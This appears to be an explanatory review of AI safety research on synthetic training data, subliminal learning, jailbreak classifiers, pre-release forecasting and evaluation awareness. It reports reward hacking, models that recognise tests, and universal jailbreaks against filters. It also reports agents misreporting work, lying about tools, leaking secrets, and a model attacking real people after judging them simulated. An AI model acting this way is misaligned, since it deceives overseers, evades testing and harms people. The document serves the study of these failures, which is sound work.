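In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) held the documents fixed and varied the later training. They invented a shipping office in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to jobs. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, a list of rules that ignores cost, and then on 8,192 example decisions. In every example, the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show whether the correct motive was following the charter or minimizing cost.

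When the charter and cost conflicted, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the rate fell to 13%. But in conversation, the two models showed similar knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at similar rates. A developer who tested the second model only by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

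The documents also had only a weak effect on compliance with rules that the examples never showed. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them. This weakens a main reason for using documents, which is to teach behaviour that developers cannot demonstrate.

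Baines and colleagues also compared kinds of later training in another model. The documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when the model was then fine-tuned on examples, but by only 8 points when it was then trained with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned before acting, reinforcement learning reduced the documents' effect only slightly. The type of later training can therefore explain part of the gap between the studies, but these results don't show that reasoning training always erases the effect.

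Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Models that learn to do this can become more willing to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this known side effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good conduct, because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model that saw reward hacking this way would not connect it with other bad behaviour.

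After training on the documents, the model expressed the new belief when answering direct questions, debating and judging its own outputs. Reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests then taught it to cheat. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. The documents had therefore worsened the misalignment that came with learning to cheat. Putting a similar message in the system prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent this misalignment.

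Training on documents was effective when the association they taught was new. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of the model on documents stating that reward hackers judge ethical questions by consequences. After learning to cheat, this copy gave noticeably more consequentialist answers. They conclude that, at the scale they tested, such training can add an association but cannot reliably override one already established in pretraining. The cheese experiment fits this explanation because few models would already connect cream cheese with patriotism.

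In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a model a short constitution using documents, example answers and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The earlier training slowed the learning of some bad behaviour but did not prevent it. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, whereas it clearly helped in the Anthropic experiments, where the model was not later rewarded for misbehaving. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

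### Traits that a reader cannot find in the data

Experiments on subliminal learning show why a developer can't guarantee that a model is safe by reading its training data, or having another model read it, and removing anything harmful. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats, and the student sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

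Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and the student to come from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise their theoretical explanation, which a simplified calculation can illustrate. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J measures how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training the student to match the teacher's outputs, with step size η, changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

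Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

Under this approximation, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the inputs are about. The argument does not apply to a student with different initial weights, because that student does not start at θ.

Tang and colleagues tested the condition on small models from the Pythia family, whose developers released versions with different initial weights and orders of training data. They compared each student's preference for the teacher's animal with that of control students.

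| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

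The signal can be spread across the whole dataset, so that someone reading one sequence at a time would find nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping each number's overall frequency but destroying any pattern within a sequence. The new data still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Abilities can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions. After training on those answers, a student built on the same base model improved at this by 16.8 percentage points, while a student from another family did not improve.

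The shared-base condition is common in safety training, because developers often use a model to write training data for itself or closely related models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data that Kutasov and colleagues used to train versions of the same model. Deleting a system prompt after generating the answers also resembles the cat experiment, in which the student never receives the teacher's instruction. Kutasov and colleagues plausibly credit the improvement to the reasons in the answers, but their experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from less visible features of the text.

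Natural language seems to carry traits more easily than numbers do. Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model with a prompted sentiment passed it on to students from other model families, an effect they call phantom transfer. Dixit (2026) reports in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* that the effect persisted after the entire dataset was paraphrased.

Dixit tested a related problem in agent data. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 1,000 records of an agent using tools, and some records contained harmful steps, such as slowing down another program. For a second dataset, Gemini removed every harmful step from these records. For a third, it wrote harmless records from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and measured how often the resulting models leaked confidential information in a scenario unrelated to the training tasks.

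| Training records | Runs that leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful records also affected the rest of each record, perhaps through the choice or order of tools. But records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start also produced more than half of the increase, so much of it comes from something other than harmful intent.

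The study used one student model, and each leak rate comes from 1,000 runs of a single prompt, so another scenario could give a different result. Blackmail stayed below 3% for every version, and separate tests of scheming found no scheming. The practical lesson for developers is to generate harmless data from the start instead of cleaning harmful data, and to test the trained model regardless of the filter's results.

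### Training on the model's own outputs

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy a fixed set of answers, with training on answers the model writes during training. One of their targets was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

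Their method uses a pair of prompts. One contains an exam question, and the other contains the same question with a false claim about the answer. The model being trained, called the student, responds to the version with the false claim. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean question and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's response. For token yₜ, the training signal is

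δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | prompt with false claim) − log P_frozen(yₜ | clean prompt),

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, δₜ is log(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.8, and training makes that token less likely. The student gradually learns to answer as if the false claim were absent.

For ordinary fine-tuning, the frozen copy answered the clean questions in advance, and the student learned to give those answers to the prompts with false claims. Averaged over three models, 15.4% of answers were sycophantic before training, 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.1% after training on the model's own outputs.

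The new method also did less damage to other abilities. On one model, ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered scores on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following by 15 to 35 percentage points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original. On two of three models, the new method also protected better than ordinary fine-tuning against attacks from another model trained to get past the chatbot's refusals. The paper gives conflicting average figures for ordinary fine-tuning in that test, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

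A copy of the same model wrote the fixed answers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the text. In the new method, the answers respond to the misleading prompt and change as the student changes, and every token receives feedback based on the frozen copy's probabilities. Any of these differences could account for the gain.

This result need not contradict Kutasov and colleagues' finding that rewritten answers worked better than the model's ordinary ones, because in both cases the improvement came from a version of the model with a better prompt or more context. Han and colleagues used that version to score the student's answers, and Kutasov and colleagues used it to write new ones. The scoring method fails if no prompt makes the original model behave well, which could happen when a developer wants to teach an unfamiliar principle.

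### Tests that models also wrote

Most of the safety tests in these experiments contain generated data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 4,174 questions, and for each of 2,671 of them, other models wrote about 2,800 documents on good choices. The fall in harmful choices from 45% to 9% on those 2,671 questions therefore comes from training on scenarios close to the test. Harmful choices also fell from 40% to 6% on the other questions, for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents. That is better evidence of a general effect, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those questions too, in the same two-choice format.

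The broader assessments can have the same weakness. Jose and Stastny used Petri, an automated tool in which one model creates a scenario and plays the other participants while a second model scores the conversation. A version of Claude did both jobs. When related models write the training data, write the tests and judge the answers, a situation that none of them generates is missing at every stage.

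Each of these experiments trains the model on one generated distribution and tests it on another. A low score on the second shows that the effect of training carries over to it. A claim about users also needs evidence that the test scenarios resemble the situations in which the model will work, and that the model does not behave differently because it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their misalignment tests, but they describe this as performance on their current tests and not as a guarantee for all situations.

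Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent trials, so the number of scenarios also limits what the scores can show. By the rule of three, even 300 independently written scenarios without a failure would only put the failure rate for that generator's scenarios below 1%.

Two of the tests rely less on invented situations. Han and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and added only the false claim. OpenAI built one of its chat tests from real ChatGPT conversations, which it selected because they tended to draw out deception. The copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on that test.

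## Measurements on deployed systems and real traffic

Developers who run a service can measure what happens in real conversations as well as in invented ones. Some of the most detailed published figures are for Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give information it should withhold.

### Filters trained on generated conversations

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one filter to read the user's input and another to read the model's output as it appears. They began with a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they call a constitution (separate from the one that describes Claude's character). A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each kind, and the researchers varied these through translation, paraphrase and simulated attacks. They also added harmless conversations,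 partly to limit wrongful refusals.

The two best-known results come from different versions of the system. The first version was a prototype meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). In their 113 reports, no jailbreak got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept.

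A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. This version also blocked over 95% of the attack attempts that the researchers had assembled in advance, compared with 14% without the filters, but nobody spent 3,000 hours looking for new ways past it.

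Anthropic also opened a demonstration system to the public for a week in February 2025, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that participants broke it within days.

The refusal figure is sound evidence about real use, even though the training data were largely model-generated. Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds partly on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured refusals on Anthropic's own traffic. Generated data was therefore used mainly in training, which is the easier case.

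### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads each response together with the request. They then reduced the compute it needed by putting a lighter check in front. In the final version, a probe reads every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned language model. In a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic, where the system scored conversations without acting on them, this version flagged 0.05% of them.

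In the table, a serious bypass is one that got answers to more than five target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Production traffic refused | Serious bypasses found | Queries by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter for request and response | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage filter | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
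| Final version with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point figure from 2025. But their re-creation of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to come from changes other than the new design, such as different thresholds, training data and subject matter.

The refusal rates also show how well a threshold carries over from one set of real conversations to another. The researchers set the first two versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, those versions refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The rates were off by a factor of up to about 2.6, but the error meant fewer refusals for ordinary users.

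The figures on bypasses are much less certain. One discovery in 198,000 queries gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000. That range includes the previous generation's rate of 1.9, so the count alone does not show that the final version is harder to break. The interval also assumes the queries are independent, but a tester who finds a weakness will keep working on it.

A footnote about the two-stage filter matters more than the interval. None of the paid testers found a single jailbreak that got answers to all the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. But experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Both groups attacked the same filter, so the paid testers' failure partly reflected who they were and how they worked.

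### False alarms and missed attacks

A developer can estimate a filter's false-alarm rate by running it on a random sample of ordinary traffic. People who ask about homework or recipes don't choose their words to set off the filter, so their requests follow roughly the same distribution before and after the developer installs it. If the filter flags 0.05% of traffic, it wrongly refuses at most 0.05%, because every wrongful refusal is a flag. Reviewers can also read the flagged conversations, which would number about 500 in a million.

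Attackers, by contrast, adapt their inputs to the filter. Suppose one in 100,000 wordings of a harmful request gets past the company's filter. A test on randomly chosen wordings would give a miss rate of 0.001%. An attacker who tries 100,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and 300,000 attempts raise the chance to 95%. If the attacker then publishes that wording and others copy it, nearly every attack succeeds, even though the filter has not changed.

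The density-ratio bound guarantees nothing here, for the same reason. If attackers all use one successful wording, failures become 100,000 times as likely as in the random test. Multiplying the tested failure rate of 0.001% by 100,000 gives a bound of 100%.

Missed attacks are also hard to count afterwards. They are among the 999,500 of every million conversations that the filter did not flag, and a second monitor can count only the attacks it detects.

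Testing by attackers therefore measures how hard people have searched without success, not how often the system fails in use. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak suggest a rate below about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, but only for similar testers attacking the same version in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues' results show how limited this estimate is. Testers of their previous-generation system, which refused far less traffic than the 2025 prototype, found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question at half detail. By their own estimates, the testers took an average of 27 hours per discovery.

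The measured false-alarm rate can change too, though usually for less hostile reasons. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration for conversations about nuclear weapons. Government secrecy and users' privacy prevented them from sharing real examples, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of generated prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic also trained it on generated prompts. In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

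The absence of false alarms was weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, even on generated prompts. Overall accuracy was 96.2% and every error was a missed case, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (the 3.8% error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate). If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

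When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some harmless real conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly cleared these conversations. Anthropic calls the real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the generated ones, but judges that the classifier performed well. For example, it caught test attacks by Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic, so readers cannot compare the classifier's accuracy there with its results on generated conversations.

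### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

Developers can also use logged conversations to test a model before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, Y, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model, X, writes the next reply.
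3. A grader, which is another language model, checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. A separate audit looks for new kinds.
4. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for X.
5. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with X and compare the rates.

The user's messages are all real, which removes most of the gap between test inputs and actual use. Some gap remains because the earlier replies came from Y and users may treat X differently.

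Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the later rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that caused trouble in the past. On the subset where the researchers could compare the two, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%.

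For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's gave a better forecast than the simulation in 9 of 20 categories, and the simulation was not better on average. This simpler method worked well because many rates had hardly changed between the two models. The simulation is more useful when a model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

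The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the test environment. Most of the largest errors came from differences between that environment and the live service, rather than from using the older model's conversations. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

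Deployment is hardest to reproduce accurately for agents, because their actions depend on files, websites and earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, so the test again relies on generated data. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When shown pairs of real and simulated continuations, a detector mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them, which is close to guessing. As with image detectors, a result near chance does not prove that the two are alike.

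The forecasts also depend on the grader, which produces both the forecast and the later measurement. Any misbehaviour that the grader always fails to detect will be missing from both, so the forecast will look accurate. A sample of a million conversations will also probably contain no example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping other tests for such cases.

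### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, whose conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the results with the rates in production.

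For kinds of misalignment such as inventing facts or hiding uncertainty, predictions were off by an average factor of 3.6. This rose to 4.0 when the grader could not read the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. Across all categories, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. Because the true rates range over four orders of magnitude, these predictions can separate common failures from rare ones, but they are too imprecise to support a stated failure rate. When Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with OpenAI's recent conversations on three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the recent conversations.

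Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents, including lying about tools and misreporting completed work. WildChat contains little such use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Long tasks with tools are in or near the uncovered region described earlier, and adding more WildChat conversations would not fill that region.

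The 37-fold figure seems to conflict with the average error of 3.6, since six of the eight misalignment categories are agent-related. An error factor can't be below 1, so those six would have to average at least 37. The two figures must therefore be different kinds of average. A few enormous errors can dominate a plain average but affect an average of logarithms much less. A typical agent-related prediction may be much better than the 37-fold figure suggests, while the worst ones are useless.

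### Agreement with fully generated tests

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, the automated tool that creates scenarios and plays the other participants. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They took overall Petri scores for 11 of the models from a published chart, where they had to infer some of the model names from release dates.

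The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, where 1 means identical order. They put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Moving one model two places would produce exactly this much disagreement.

This is surprising, because Petri is designed to elicit rare and serious misconduct in long invented scenarios, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Results on WildChat may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how models behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about what to refuse, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about serious misconduct. They don't know which explanation is right.

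We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, but the second requires fewer assumptions, only that common faults make up much of an overall score, as they tend to in any average. Both sets of scores also followed a similar trend over time, so release dates alone could produce some of the agreement. A better test would be to compare the WildChat scores with Petri's scores for individual kinds of serious misconduct.

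A developer could use a perfect ranking to choose the safer of two models, but not to promise customers that either fails less than 0.1% of the time, because a ranking doesn't give failure rates.

A judge from OpenAI might also favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was another OpenAI model.

### Models that recognise tests

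Generated tests can also differ from real use because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Other researchers use the term for the recognition alone, so interpreting a reported figure depends on which definition it uses.

To measure how easily GPT-5.2 can recognise tests, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model full conversation records and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The total variation distance between test and production records is therefore at least about 0.94. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for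 a file with a particular name. People wrote several of these tests, so human-written data, like generated data, can be distinguishable from real traffic.

Being able to recognise a test is different from thinking about it unprompted. The share of cases in which GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated was 1.2% to 26.8% in the alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in production. Simulated deployments stayed within a factor of 2.6 of production on every measure, because they use real users' messages.

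The rate can be much higher in newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the same figure.

This could undermine a test in the way the worst-case proofs describe. Odunlami and colleagues' bad classifier has to detect generated data, and a model that recognises tests can already do so. If the model behaved well only when it classified its input as a test, its score on generated scenarios would not be evidence of how it behaves with users.

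The 96% figure does not show that the model does this, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have otherwise. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this point about the same model. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, a reading of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good result.

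Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real, because it may wrongly reach the same conclusion in deployment.

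Developers can make tests more realistic. AISI built a tool on top of Petri to imitate real deployment environments, and simulated deployment goes further by starting from real conversations. Developers still need to compare the results of both methods with behaviour after release.

### What outsiders can check

That comparison requires production data, which developers can seldom share because the conversations are private. Anthropic measured the refusal rates of its own filters, and OpenAI measured the accuracy of its own forecasts. The logs for OpenAI's main study left out business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, so even OpenAI tested its forecasts on only part of its traffic.

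The false-alarm rate on real traffic is the easiest quantity to measure, but outsiders have the least access to it. An independent tester can refute a claim that no universal jailbreak exists by finding one, as experts did with Anthropic's two-stage filter. Confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, however, requires a random sample of real traffic. The tester could run the filter on WildChat as a rough substitute, but for Anthropic's first two 2026 versions, refusal rates on WildChat were 1.4 and 2.6 times those in production. Only Anthropic could have made that comparison, because it required production data.
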